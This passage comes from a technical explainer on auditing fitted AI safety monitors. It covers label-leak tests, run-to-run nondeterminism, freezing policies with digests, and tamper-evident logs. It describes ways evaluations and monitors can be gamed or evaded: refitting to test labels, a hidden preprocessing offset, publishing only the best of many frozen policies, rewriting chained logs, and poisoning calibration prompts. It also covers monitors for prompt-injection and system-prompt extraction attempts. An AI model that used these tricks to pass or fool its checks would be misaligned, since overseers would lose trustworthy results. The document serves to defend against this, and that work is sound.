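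Changing the test labels also won't reveal test cases that were copied into the training set beforehand, because the copies keep their old labels and the refitted policy stays the same. Searching for duplicates is a better way to find them. Changing the labels can't reveal a step that uses only the test inputs, such as rescaling features on the full dataset. To rule this out, developers can change the test inputs too and check that the policy still stays the same.

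### The usual permutation test

The term "permutation test" usually refers to a different procedure, which shuffles the labels in the training data and checks whether performance falls to chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who want to use published AI models but don't program, recommends this test when results look too good. After training on shuffled labels, the model should have an AUROC of about 0.5. A much higher value suggests that information is still getting through, perhaps because of a leak or an error in the evaluation.

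*The Model's Tell* (2026) applies this check to probes, small classifiers trained to recognize attempts to extract confidential text from a language model by reading the model's activations. With shuffled labels, the AUROC for detecting attempts to extract the system prompt was between 0.500 and 0.521 for two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The paper takes this as evidence that contamination in the evaluation does not explain the probes' scores with unshuffled labels.

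That conclusion doesn't extend to the alarm threshold. Suppose developers train the monitor's scorer on shuffled labels but still choose the threshold t on the test set. The scores are useless, so the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, falls to about 0.5 and the usual test passes. A label-perturbation test would catch this leak because it compares the thresholds themselves, not the monitor's performance.

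Korkmaz's package offers two versions of the usual test. One retrains the model after each shuffle. The other is faster and keeps the predictions fixed while shuffling the labels they are scored against. The faster version can't test label independence, because it never refits the policy.

Korkmaz used the faster version on 9,000 simulated datasets, some with planted leaks. When the inputs contained no real signal, the test flagged 92% to 99% of datasets with either of two kinds of leak and every dataset with a third. It also flagged 7.8% of the clean datasets, compared with the intended 5%. When the inputs did contain real signal, the test could flag clean pipelines at high rates, because it detects any link between predictions and labels, whether from a leak or from a model that works.

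These detection rates come from the package's developer and concern simulated leaks, most of them columns computed directly from the outcome. They don't apply to the label-perturbation test. No published study appears to have measured how often that test catches leaks in real pipelines, so p is unknown for a typical leak. Researchers could estimate it by running the test on released code with known leaks, such as the four intrusion detectors that Moon and colleagues found to be using attack labels.

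## Telling a leak from ordinary differences between runs

If changing the test labels changes the fitted policy, the labels may have leaked, or the fit may vary from run to run. To tell these apart, developers first need to rerun the fit with nothing changed and measure how much the two policies differ, which is the rerun difference. If it is zero, any change in the policy after a change of labels needs an explanation. Otherwise, developers have to check whether changing the labels changes the policy by more than the rerun difference.

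### Why the same fit can give different policies

Runs with the same seed can still differ. A fit may use separate random-number generators in Python, NumPy and PyTorch, and a script may seed only one of them. The order in which Python lists a set of strings also depends on a "hash seed" that many scripts never fix, so if a pipeline keeps its feature names in a set, the columns may reach the classifier in a different order each time. Library updates can add randomness too. Lu and Yan found that from SciPy 1.15 onward, a matrix routine in one of their detectors picks a new random starting point for every run, and 32 of 50 pairs of identically configured runs differed.

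Parallel arithmetic can also cause differences between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its last digits. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads. When several threads add to the same total, their additions happen in an effectively random order, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains.

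Training can amplify these tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one bit of the initial parameters leads to a very different final model. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers on GPUs with the initial weights and data order fixed. Test accuracy still had a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.027 when the seeds varied too, so the GPU alone accounted for a little over half of the variance. Frameworks have since added more deterministic options.

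Data order can change even with a fixed seed. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that outsiders can replay each step exactly. They note that conventional data loaders deliver training examples in a different order when the number of parallel workers changes. An update to cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, can also switch the routine behind a layer without any change in the user's code, according to *Mojo* (2026). Two identical policies can have different files because formats such as gzip can store the time of saving.

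The same language-model call can return different outputs even at temperature 0. Servers process several customers' requests in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch's size can change the order of the arithmetic, and that fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions. When the model ran with routines whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

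Some models ignore the temperature setting. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that the setting has no effect and triggers no error, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports, so a developer may wrongly believe the setting has made the calls repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may replace the model behind a name without notice. Refits a month apart may therefore use different models.

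### When scoring changes the training

As the graph benchmark showed, scoring the test set during training can change the model without using any labels. Suppose a generator produces a fixed sequence of random numbers from its seed. Training uses the first 1,000 to shuffle its examples, and then shuffling the test cases for scoring uses another 100. When training resumes, it continues from number 1,101 instead of 1,001, so the later examples come in a different order and produce a different model. The policy still satisfies label independence if scoring uses the same number of draws whatever the labels are.

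Lu and Yan measured this side effect in 120 runs, covering four graph anomaly detectors, three datasets, five data splits and two hyperparameter settings. They isolated scoring from training by restoring the states of the random number generators, including PyTorch's separate GPU generator. The table gives the mean changes for the tuned settings, in points of 0.01 AUROC.

| How they chose the checkpoint | Change after isolating scoring | Standard deviation across six seeds |
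|---|---|---|
| Best test score | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Held-out normal graphs | 0.46 | 0.56 |

On average, the side effect was smaller than one standard deviation between seeds. One of the 12 detector-dataset combinations ran on a GPU and varied even between identical reruns. Excluding it raises the change in the last row to 0.82. Changing the seed would still produce a difference of about that size, since the difference between two seeds has a standard deviation of roughly 0.79, √2 times that of a single seed.

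Individual combinations moved much more, by up to 3.29 points in one direction and 3.54 in the other. Such shifts hardly matter for a benchmark average, but a label-perturbation test compares individual policies, where a three-point shift could easily be mistaken for a leak. Restoring the generators after scoring or giving the scoring code its own generator prevents this.

### Requiring identical files

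An exact comparison is the easiest to interpret, so developers should make the fit as deterministic as they can:

- Fix every seed, including Python's hash seed.
- Keep the machine, library versions and number of workers the same.
- Turn on the framework's deterministic operations, or fit on a CPU.
- Save the policy in a format that contains no dates and has a fixed order.
- Record each language-model reply with the complete request, and reuse it only when the new request is identical.

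They then run the fit twice with the same labels and compare the digests of the two policy files. If the digests match, they change the labels and run the fit again. A single different digest now fails the test, unless the developers can trace it to a harmless cause such as extra random draws.

Many fitted policies are simple enough to reproduce exactly. Lu and Yan's CPU reruns with fixed seeds gave identical losses and scores, and Roth found no variation between seeds for logistic regression. On a GPU, only one of the six types of training loop that Lu and Yan checked reproduced exactly. Deterministic GPU operations are often slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one remedy, fixing the order of addition, reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%.

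The fit only has to repeat on one machine. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between CPU and GPU (*Reproducibility*, 2026), but developers can run both fits in the same environment. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, however, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran a language model on two server instances with identical settings, and 116 of 397 results differed at the same seed. One instance had compiled its computation graph and the other had loaded it from a cache, which may explain the difference. Both fits should therefore use the same running server.

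If only part of the fit varies between runs, developers can test the rest exactly. For example, they might train a scorer once on a GPU, save its scores and refit only the threshold with changed test labels. The scorer's training then needs a separate test, because the saved scores may already depend on the test labels.

### Measuring the rerun difference

When a fit can't be made deterministic, the rerun difference becomes the baseline. Bounite and Iklassov use the same idea in security tests of AI agents, which record whether an attack succeeded in each case. These results should not depend on "content-free state", their term for details such as the hash seed that have nothing to do with the agent, the attack or the defense. They change one such detail, rerun the test and call the share of cases with a different result its influence. The share that differs between two runs with nothing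 changed is the floor. Only influence above the floor is evidence that the detail affects the results. In a label-perturbation test, the test labels are the detail that changes, and the rerun difference is the floor.

Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on 400 cases from Agent Security Bench, using a deterministic server. Plain reruns changed no results for any model, but changing the hash seed changed up to 17% of one model's results. The benchmark put the tool names in a Python set, so the seed decided where the attacker's tool appeared in the agent's list. Because plain reruns changed nothing, Bounite and Iklassov could trace these changes to the seed. Through commercial APIs, plain reruns changed 13.8% of the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, so they could no longer separate the seed's effect from ordinary differences between runs.

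A leak can also exist without making runs disagree more often. Suppose the fit is noisy, so that 50% of the policies fitted with the original labels block a certain case, and changing the labels raises this to 60%. Two runs with the original labels disagree on the case 50% of the time, and so do one run with the original labels and one with the changed labels. To find this leak, developers need to repeat the fit many times with each set of labels and compare how often the policies block the case.

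Bounite and Iklassov warn that finding no influence across the values tested does not rule out influence from untested values. In their data, testing three to six seeds revealed 1.5 to 2.3 times as many seed-dependent cases as testing two. Similarly, finding no influence from the labels tried does not rule out influence from other labels.

### A randomization test

Suppose developers run a noisy fit 19 times with the original labels and once with changed labels. They choose a distance between policies in advance, such as the share of cases that two policies decide differently, and calculate each run's average distance from the other 19. The one-sided p-value is

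p = (number of runs at least as far from the others as the changed run) / 20,

where the count includes the changed run itself. If the labels have no effect, the changed run is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. It will be the most distant of the 20 about one time in 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, however different the changed policy is.

The calculation has to treat all 20 runs alike. If developers measured every run's distance from the average of the 19 unchanged ones, the unchanged runs would tend to be closer to that average because they helped to set it, and the p-value would be too small.

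The test also requires the runs to be exchangeable when the labels have no effect, meaning that the 20 results would be just as likely in any other order. The runs are not exchangeable if the changed run uses a different type of GPU, if a provider updates the language model just before it, or if the 19 unchanged runs share one seed and the changed run has another. Developers can guard against gradual changes in the environment by choosing at random which of the 20 runs gets the changed labels. They should also delete each run's files before the next one starts, so that no run can affect a later one.

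A single changed run is a weak test. If the fitted thresholds follow a normal distribution and the leak shifts them by two standard deviations, the changed run will be the most distant of the 20 only about 45% of the time. If the 20 runs are instead divided into ten for each set of labels, comparing the average thresholds will detect this leak about 99% of the time. The p-value is then the share of the 184,756 ways of splitting the runs into two groups of ten that give a difference at least as large as the one observed. All ten changed runs should use the same changed labels, because different sets might shift the threshold in opposite directions.

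Bounite and Iklassov tried a version with six runs per group, which allows 924 ways to split the runs and a two-sided p-value as low as about 0.002. They planted artificial defenses that lowered one model's rate of successful attacks by three percentage points. Their test detected the effect in all 2,000 trials, while a standard test on one run from each group detected it in 29.5%. All the trials reused the same 12 runs, so these rates are only illustrative.

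A false alarm becomes more likely as developers test more sets of labels. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will raise a false alarm about half the time. Correcting for this requires a cutoff below 0.05, but a test that compares one changed run with 19 unchanged runs cannot produce a p-value that low.

### What to compare

Comparing every parameter is the most sensitive option when the fit is deterministic. But the parameters of a large neural network trained on a GPU may differ so much between reruns that a leak is hard to see. Two networks can also make identical decisions with different parameters, for instance if they contain the same internal units in a different order.

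Thresholds are easy to compare between runs, but only if the scorer stays the same. If retraining raises all scores by 0.1, a threshold that also rises by 0.1 leaves every decision unchanged. Scores from language models also add noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary between runs mostly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. A threshold fitted to probabilities around 0.5 is therefore likely to vary more than one fitted near 0.99.

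A policy's scores or thresholds can change without changing any of its decisions. For example, if the threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.52 and no case scores between the two, every decision stays the same. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), two executions of the same models produced different text for 22,159 of 65,536 outputs, but the yes-or-no label assigned to each output never changed. Developers should compare decisions case by case, because the policy exists to make them, and also keep the scores and thresholds behind them.

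A fixed tolerance, such as accepting any difference below 3% of decisions, can miss a small leak. Dai and colleagues found eleven memorized exceptions in an agent-written program, which would pass because eleven of 500 decisions is only 2.2%. If 50 of 1,000 test cases are harmful, ten changed decisions are 1% of the total but can change recall by 20 percentage points.

A tolerance on the overall score hides even more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Bounite and Iklassov's tests of Gemma-3-27B, changing the seed altered 7% of the results but left the rate of successful attacks at 8.2%. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a study by Pham and colleagues in which identical training runs differed by up to 2.9% in overall accuracy and by up to 52.4% for a single class.

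Developers might instead set the tolerance to the largest difference they have seen between reruns. This adjusts for noise, but it also means that a pipeline whose policies vary more between runs can pass the test with a larger leak.

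## Freezing the policy before the labels are opened

A label-perturbation test checks the fitting process, but the evaluator scores a single policy, which developers should freeze before anyone reads a test label. They do this by saving the file or files that fully determine the policy's decisions (the policy artifact) and recording a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the artifact changes. Otherwise, if fitting gives different results from run to run, developers could refit until the test score looked good.

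### What the artifact must contain

A threshold doesn't determine any decision by itself. The artifact also needs everything that turns a request into a score and a score into an action:

- the threshold at full precision, and the rule for scores exactly equal to it
- the preprocessing code and anything fitted with it, such as averages used for rescaling
- the scorer's weights, or the exact version of a hosted model
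- all prompts and sampling settings
- the code that runs the policy, with its library versions
- the fallback, meaning what the policy does when it has no usable score
- the starting state of anything that changes during use, such as a budget for calls to a second model

If developers record only the digest of the threshold file, someone can still fit the policy to the test labels by changing another file. In the monitor from the earlier examples, the threshold file contains t = 0.3, and a separate preprocessing file contains an offset, initially 0, which the monitor subtracts from every score. The monitor blocks all ten test cases, six of them benign, for a loss of 6. Someone who has seen the test labels then changes the offset to 0.4. The harmful test cases now score between 0.32 and 0.55, so the monitor still blocks them, but no benign case scores above 0.25. The loss falls to 0, just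 as if the threshold had moved to 0.7, and the digest of the threshold file still matches.

The rule for scores equal to the threshold matters most when scores take only a few values. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 60, many cases may score exactly 60, and whether they are blocked depends on whether the policy blocks at 60 or only above it.

*Poisoned into Action* (Wu, Chang and Yan, 2026) measures the effect of changing a single fallback rule. A model chose whether to release documents and how to handle security incidents, and a gate determined whether each choice was carried out. The gate removed each low-trust source from the evidence, reran the model, and allowed the action only if the answer stayed the same. In its first version, the gate blocked the action if the evidence contained no low-trust source. Changing this rule raised the number of correct actions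 on clean inputs from 44 to 56 out of 60, with the same answers from the model.

Developers can't freeze the weights of a model that another company hosts. Wu and colleagues checked the model version that the service reported in each valid response, but providers can change a model without changing its name. If developers save the policy's decisions on all the test inputs before opening the labels, later changes to the model can't affect the test result. The deployed policy may still behave differently after an update.

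*Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026), which tests software for correcting errors in quantum computers, has a good format for listing the contents of a freeze. Its manifest gives the path, role, size and digest of every file that affects a result, and a combined digest for the whole set. It also records the platform, library versions, code commit and whether the code had uncommitted changes.

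### Digests, signatures, storage and timestamps

SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest. Changing a single character gives a different digest, and nobody has found two different files with the same one. If the policy file's digest after the test matches the one recorded before the labels were opened, the file has not changed.

The same policy can have several digests, because a digest depends on every byte. A program reads `{"t":0.3}` and `{"t": 0.30}` as the same data, but their digests differ. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a single standard form for JSON, the text format in this example, so that programs can save the same data as the same bytes. Keeping the original file without re-saving it also works.

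Rounding is a more serious problem because it changes the policy. If a program saves a threshold of 0.6849 as 0.68, the monitor will block a case scoring 0.682 that it would have allowed before. The evaluator should therefore load the policy from the saved file rather than from the fitting program's memory.

Developers have to keep the file as well as the digest. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of when language models decline to answer, kept the digest of its frozen plan but not an exact copy of the file. Its log records no later change to the hypotheses or measures, but readers can't check this against the digest because nobody can reconstruct a file from its digest.

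A digest stored beside the artifact catches accidental changes, but anyone who deliberately replaces the artifact can replace the digest too. A digital signature makes this harder because the developers create it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that signs a list of digests, so one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration and tokenizer files. The signature shows that someone with the private key approved this set of files, but it doesn't stop that person from signing a different set later.

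Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting the original for a fixed period. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, combines write-once locks with an append-only version history. It restores an old version without a new approval only if the history shows that this version, with the same digest, was once in production. Developers can still store a second artifact next to the first and later claim they meant to test the second.

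A trusted timestamp is evidence that the artifact existed by a given time, but it doesn't show that nobody had read the test labels. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001) describes a protocol in which the developers send a digest of the artifact to an independent authority, which signs it together with the time. The artifact itself can stay private because the authority receives only the digest. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* has one external timestamp, which shows that its plan existed before the researchers graded the models' answers. The models had already produced those answers by then, and the evidence for the order of the earlier steps comes from the researchers' own records.

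### A worked case: Audit-First VAPO

Hu and colleagues built freezing into Audit-First VAPO, the method introduced earlier for deciding which updates to apply to a language model during training. The main experiment uses Qwen3.5-0.8B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. An automatic verifier judges the model's answers, and each judgment leads to a proposed update. An update is harmful if the verifier was wrong and the update would push the model in the wrong direction. A policy can accept an update, appeal to a second verifier or abstain.

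The procedure has six steps:

1. Build a finite family of policies with different thresholds on a design set, without using its correct labels, and freeze the family.
2. Run every policy once on a separate calibration set. Save its actions, its calls to the second verifier and the remaining call budget.
3. Join the correct labels to the saved actions.
4. Calculate bounds on each policy's harm, coverage and calls.
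5. Choose one of the policies that meet all three limits, or abstain on every update if none does.
6. Freeze the choice, run it on the test set, save its actions, and only then open the test labels.

Saving the actions in step 2 prevents anyone from adjusting a policy after seeing which of its calibration decisions were wrong. The calibration labels may influence the choice in step 5, because the bounds hold for every policy in the family at once.

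For each record, let b be 1 if the policy accepts the update, h be 1 if it accepts a harmful update, and a be 1 if it appeals. Each is 0 otherwise. Coverage is the average of b. Selected harmful risk, the share of accepted updates that are harmful, is the average of h divided by the average of b. Hu and colleagues want this risk to be at most a target ρ. They bound the average of h − ρb rather than the ratio itself. If a policy accepts some updates, this average is zero or negative exactly when the policy meets the target.

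For k policies and n calibration records, the margin is

m = √(ln(3k/d) / (2n)).

This is the Hoeffding margin from earlier, with the accepted risk of a wrong bound, d, divided among three bounds for each of k policies. A policy qualifies if

- average of (h − ρb) + m ≤ 0
- average of b − m ≥ the minimum coverage
- average of a + m ≤ the maximum call rate.

The rule chooses the qualifying policy with the highest lower bound on coverage. It then stores the policy, limits and bounds in a certificate, along with a digest of the saved calibration actions.

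The shared call budget makes the records depend on one another, because an appeal on one update leaves fewer calls for the rest. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality allows for this dependence and gives the same margin, but the certificate then covers only the average risk over this particular sequence of records, given what had happened before each one. The order of the records also affects the result. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the order in three ways, the selected harmful risk varied from 0.0688 to 0.0721.

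A new task, verifier, prompt or batch of model answers requires a new certificate on fresh calibration data. For example, the policy certified on GSM8K had a selected harmful risk of 0.1067 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems. This was above its target of 0.08 and no better than the 0.1038 from accepting every update. Recalibrating on SVAMP problems lowered the risk to 0.0737. The values of d for all the certificates have to add up to no more than the total risk the developers accept.

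The target was also 0.08 in the main GSM8K experiment. The policy had a selected harmful risk of 0.0697 and a coverage of 0.4125, while accepting every update gave a risk of 0.0914. The model trained with the policy solved 74.1% of the test problems, and the model that accepted every update solved 70.5%. Hu and colleagues report that 57 of 60 runs satisfied the certificate across several kinds of verifier error. Nobody has replicated these results.

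### Checking the certificate's arithmetic

The average of h − ρb equals coverage multiplied by the difference between the risk and the target. For the main result, this is

0.4125 × (0.0697 − 0.08) = −0.00425.

A policy with these figures qualifies only if the margin m is at most 0.00425. The paper doesn't state how many policies were in the family. With 20 policies and d = 0.05, ln(3k/d) is 7.09, so the calibration set would need

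n = 7.09 / (2 × 0.00425²),

or about 196,000 records. The paper gives the size of the GSM8K calibration set as 512.

With 512 records and 20 policies, the margin is 0.083. A perfect policy that accepted every update, with none of them harmful, would average −0.08. Adding the margin gives 0.003, which is above zero, so even this policy would not qualify. The method should have abstained on every update under its own rule.

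A smaller family of policies doesn't solve the problem. Even with a single policy, the margin is 0.063, so a policy that accepted no harmful updates would still need at least 79% coverage to qualify. A more precise statistical method would not help enough either. At the reported rates, 512 records would include about 211 accepted updates, about 15 of them harmful. Even for one policy fixed in advance, those counts are compatible with a true risk of up to about 11%.

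The 512 may count problems, each of which could supply many records. Reaching 196,000 records would then take about 383 per problem and about ten times the 19,359 verifier calls that the paper counts for the whole training run. Yet the paper reports a total cost only 16% above ordinary training.

The paper reports two failures in 60 runs at a target of 0.08 and six at a target of 0.06, which is also hard to explain. With 20 policies, the margin is more than ten times the standard error of the average of h − ρb at the reported rates, whatever the sample size. If the assumptions hold, the harm bound should almost never fail, and the other two bounds should fail less than once in 60 runs.

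It is also unclear which method produced some of the figures. The main table reports an accuracy of 74.1%, a coverage of 0.4125 and a relative cost of 1.16 for the new method. An appendix reports the same three figures for an earlier version, VAPO-legacy, which has different results in the main table.

The risk of 0.0697 could still be a correct measurement on held-out data, but the published figures don't support the claim that the stated rule certified this policy. The certificate is supposed to store the bounds, so publishing it with the size of the policy family and the number of calibration records would probably show whether it did. Developers can do the same calculation before collecting labels. At the same coverage and with the same 20 policies, certifying a policy with a true risk of 2% against a target of 8% would take about 5,800 records.

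### What freezing does not prove

Test labels can leak into a policy before anyone freezes it. Suppose the developers fit the monitor on the pooled calibration and test data, which gives a threshold of t = 0.5. They then save the artifact, sign it, obtain a timestamp and ask the evaluator to score it. The digest will match and the dates will be in the right order, even though the developers used the test labels to choose the threshold. Freezing rules out only later changes, so developers still need access controls and label-perturbation tests to guard against earlier leaks.

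Developers could also freeze 100 policies, test them all and publish only the best one, whose artifact would pass every digest, signature and timestamp check. As calculated earlier, a valid 95% bound for the best of 100 policies on 1,000 test cases needs a margin of 0.062, but a reader who knew of only one policy would use 0.039.

The remedy, as in *FLMNet*, is to freeze a list of everything to be tested and report every result. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on how language models should handle conflicting information, does this for each of its external tests. Before any model produces an output on a test, the researchers write the system, the commands for every baseline, the data files, the scoring code and the hypotheses to one file, together with their digests. They then run the test once. Including the scoring code matters because changing how it counts errors can improve a result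 even if the policy stays the same.

### When a frozen threshold performs badly

People are most tempted to refit a policy when it narrowly fails its test or fails for a reason that seems easy to fix. Gao (2026) reports one such failure in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The monitor reads an agent's activations just after the agent receives a tool result containing a malicious instruction, and predicts whether the agent will carry it out. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a case as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any run in which the agent did not carry out the instruction.

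Gao aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Gao took the highest score among the safe attempts in each of 100 calibration cases and set the threshold at the fifth highest of those scores. This gave a 95% upper bound of 8.92% on the false-positive rate. On the test set, the monitor raised a false alarm in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.67%.

The bound assumes that the calibration and test cases come from the same distribution. If they did, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be only 0.17%, so the two sets probably differed in a way that mattered, perhaps partly because they contained different user tasks. A certificate from one set of tasks may therefore fail on another, even within the same benchmark.

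Gao recorded digests of the thresholds before the test, used the test set once, and reported the failure without refitting. Raising the threshold until only seven cases set off the alarm would have given a rate of 9.3%, which appears to meet the 10% target. But the threshold would have been fitted to the test labels, so the result would be weak evidence about the rate in the next 75 cases.

Gao made one correction after the test. The bound requires the monitor to flag only scores above the threshold, but the frozen rule also flagged scores equal to it. No test score equaled a threshold, so the correction changed no decisions. Disclosing a correction like this and checking its effect on every decision lets readers judge whether it mattered.

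In another experiment, Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases that included a safe attempt. Even the highest of n scores can serve as a threshold with 95% confidence only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where α is the permitted false-positive rate. A 10% limit requires 29 cases, and a 5% limit requires 59. With too few cases, Gao's procedure sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao counts this as an abstention, not as a false-positive rate of zero.

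Audit-First VAPO blocks every update when it abstains, whereas a monitor that abstains by setting an infinite threshold lets every action through. A deployed monitor would need a safer fallback, such as sending cases to a person.

A frozen threshold can also stop working when the underlying model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* examines probes that flag harmful prompts. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts and kept it fixed while they replaced the language model with an updated one. They made 18 comparisons, nine in each of two phases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight comparisons in the first phase and two in the second, and it fell by at least half in one other comparison.

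In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In comparisons where the rate doubled or halved, AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, because an update can shift all the scores while barely changing their order. Developers who monitored only AUROC would have missed these changes.

Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase. This requires no new labels, but the stored prompts need protection from tampering. A threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 prompts has to be near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score very high can raise the threshold into the range of those harmful scores. In the researchers' tests, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

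### New versions and fresh test data

Refitting after a failure is often the right decision, since nobody should keep using a monitor with far too many false alarms. The problem is presenting the refitted policy as if it had passed the original test. A workable rule has four parts:

1. Keep the failed artifact and publish its result.
2. Give the changed policy a new version number and digest, and name the version it replaces.
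3. Treat the old test set as fitting data if its results influenced the change in any way.
4. Freeze the new version and test it on labeled cases that have influenced neither version.

The third part follows Meiklejohn's rule from earlier, and applies even if the refit uses only calibration data.

When developers reset the threshold on schedule after a model update, the test labels don't influence the new threshold if the procedure was fixed in advance and reads only stored calibration prompts. The developers can then reuse the old test cases, but have to score them again with the updated model. They can also reuse a test set if the evaluator told them only whether the policy passed, but they then need the wider margin given earlier, which is 0.043 instead of 0.039 after one such reply on 1,000 cases.

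*Don't Pick a Winner* shows how to make a correction while a test is under way. After freezing the plan for their third test, the researchers found a flaw in their measurements on earlier data. Before reading any answers or scores from the third test, they wrote a dated amendment with its own digest. The amendment added a new version of one component and a corrected scoring method. It also kept the old version with all its original measures, so readers can compare the results with and without the change.

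Developers who expect to need several versions of a policy can set aside several test sets at the start and open one for each version. Splitting the labeled cases this way makes each estimate less precise. With 3,000 cases in a single test set, the 95% margin for one policy is 0.022, but with three sets of 1,000 it rises to 0.039 for each version.

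## What records show an auditor

An auditor who was not present for the fit has to reconstruct it from records. There are six claims to check.

| Claim | Record | Who produces it | How it could be wrong or forged | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fitting process could not read the test labels | Results of permission tests | Evaluator's operator | The tests use a different account from the fit, or somebody changes the permissions later | That no other copy of the labels existed |
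| It did not read them | Access log of the label storage | Evaluator's operator | An administrator deletes entries or turns logging off | That nobody passed on labels they were allowed to read |
| The policy does not change with them | Report of a label-perturbation test, including a planted leak | Developers or, better, the auditor | The developers test a different pipeline or leave out a failed test | That other label changes would also have no effect |
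| The policy existed before anyone opened the labels | Artifact's digest with an outside timestamp, and the access log | Timestamp authority and evaluator's operator | Somebody reads a copy that the log doesn't cover | That earlier test results had no influence on the design |
| The evaluator scored the frozen policy | Signed score report with the artifact's digest | Evaluator | The evaluator copies the expected digest without checking the file | That the developers deployed the same policy |
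| The developers hid no other attempts | List of planned tests and a count of scoring requests | Developers and evaluator | The developers score other policies on their own copy of the labels | That the list includes every team and agent involved |

An access log can show an auditor who read the test labels, but it can show that nobody else did only if every read has to go through the storage that writes the log.

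### Chained logs

In a chained log, every entry contains the digest of the entry before it, which makes later changes easier to detect. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version, which calculates

dᵢ = SHA-256(eventᵢ, dᵢ₋₁)

for each entry. The first entry uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous digest. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the digests in order and looks for the first mismatch.

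If somebody changes the time in entry 3 of a six-entry log, the stored d₃ no longer matches the entry. If they correct d₃, it no longer matches the copy in entry 4. But a person who controls the whole log can correct entries 4, 5 and 6 too, and the log will then pass the check. Signing the entries doesn't prevent this if the same person holds the signing key.

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) applies a chained log to coding agents. It checks each action an agent requests against an access policy, which is a set of written rules rather than a fitted policy. Each entry's digest covers the action, the decision, the time, the access policy and the previous entry's digest. CATP writes the entry to disk before letting the agent act, and blocks the action if the write fails. Storage for test labels could likewise record each read before releasing anything. Every release would then leave an entry, provided the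 storage software works correctly and nobody can bypass it.

Zhou tested what an auditor can detect in a log of 600 entries. The auditor held a digest of the first 400 entries, and nobody who altered the log could also alter the digest.

| Log shown to the auditor | Check of the chain alone | Check against the outside digest |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 entries | Pass | Pass |
| First 550 entries | Pass | Pass |
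| First 350 entries | Pass | Fail |
| All 600, with entry 100 altered | Fail | Fail |

The altered log failed the first check only because nobody had recalculated the later digests. Recalculating them for a chain of 50,000 entries would probably take about as long as the 1.1 seconds or so that Zhou's program took to check a chain of that length and compute one digest for all its entries. After that, only the outside digest would reveal the change.

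Nobody could tell from the outside digest that the last 50 entries were missing, because it covered only the first 400. Developers of a fitted policy should therefore send the log's latest digest to an outside party right after the freeze and again right after scoring. Zhou's program prepares a file to send, which is under 200 bytes however long the log is, but somebody has to send it. The auditor should get the digest directly from the outside party.

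Developers could also keep two complete logs, submit a digest of each, and show the auditor whichever log looks better. A public append-only log would at least make both digests visible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log, with consistency proofs that make deleted or altered entries detectable.

Records can contradict one another even when their signatures are valid and the chain is intact. CATP issues signed receipts that repeat details from a log entry. Zhou made receipts with valid signatures but wrong details, and the checking program accepted five of them, including one with the wrong decision and one with the wrong time. It rejected all five after Zhou added the missing comparisons. Similarly, an auditor has to compare the policy digest and times in a signed score report with those in the log.

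Logging software can also discard information before it calculates a digest. For one agent, CATP joined the parts of a command with spaces, so two commands that did different things received the same digest. Similarly, if the software rounded thresholds, two different fitted policies could receive the same digest.

### Provenance records

A provenance record describes the steps and inputs that produced a file. With in-toto, an open framework for software, the project's owner first writes a layout that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then records the command and the files involved. For the monitor, the layout might allow only the evaluator to split the data and score the policy, and only a separate fitting service to fit it. The auditor can then check that the file the fitting service produced has the same digest as the file the evaluator scored.

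SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines a provenance record for software builds. Fitting a policy turns code and data into a file, much as a build does, so the same fields could describe the fitting process.

| SLSA field | Possible contents for the monitor |
|---|---|
| `subject` | Digest of the policy artifact |
| `externalParameters` | Candidate thresholds, cost of each type of error, random seed |
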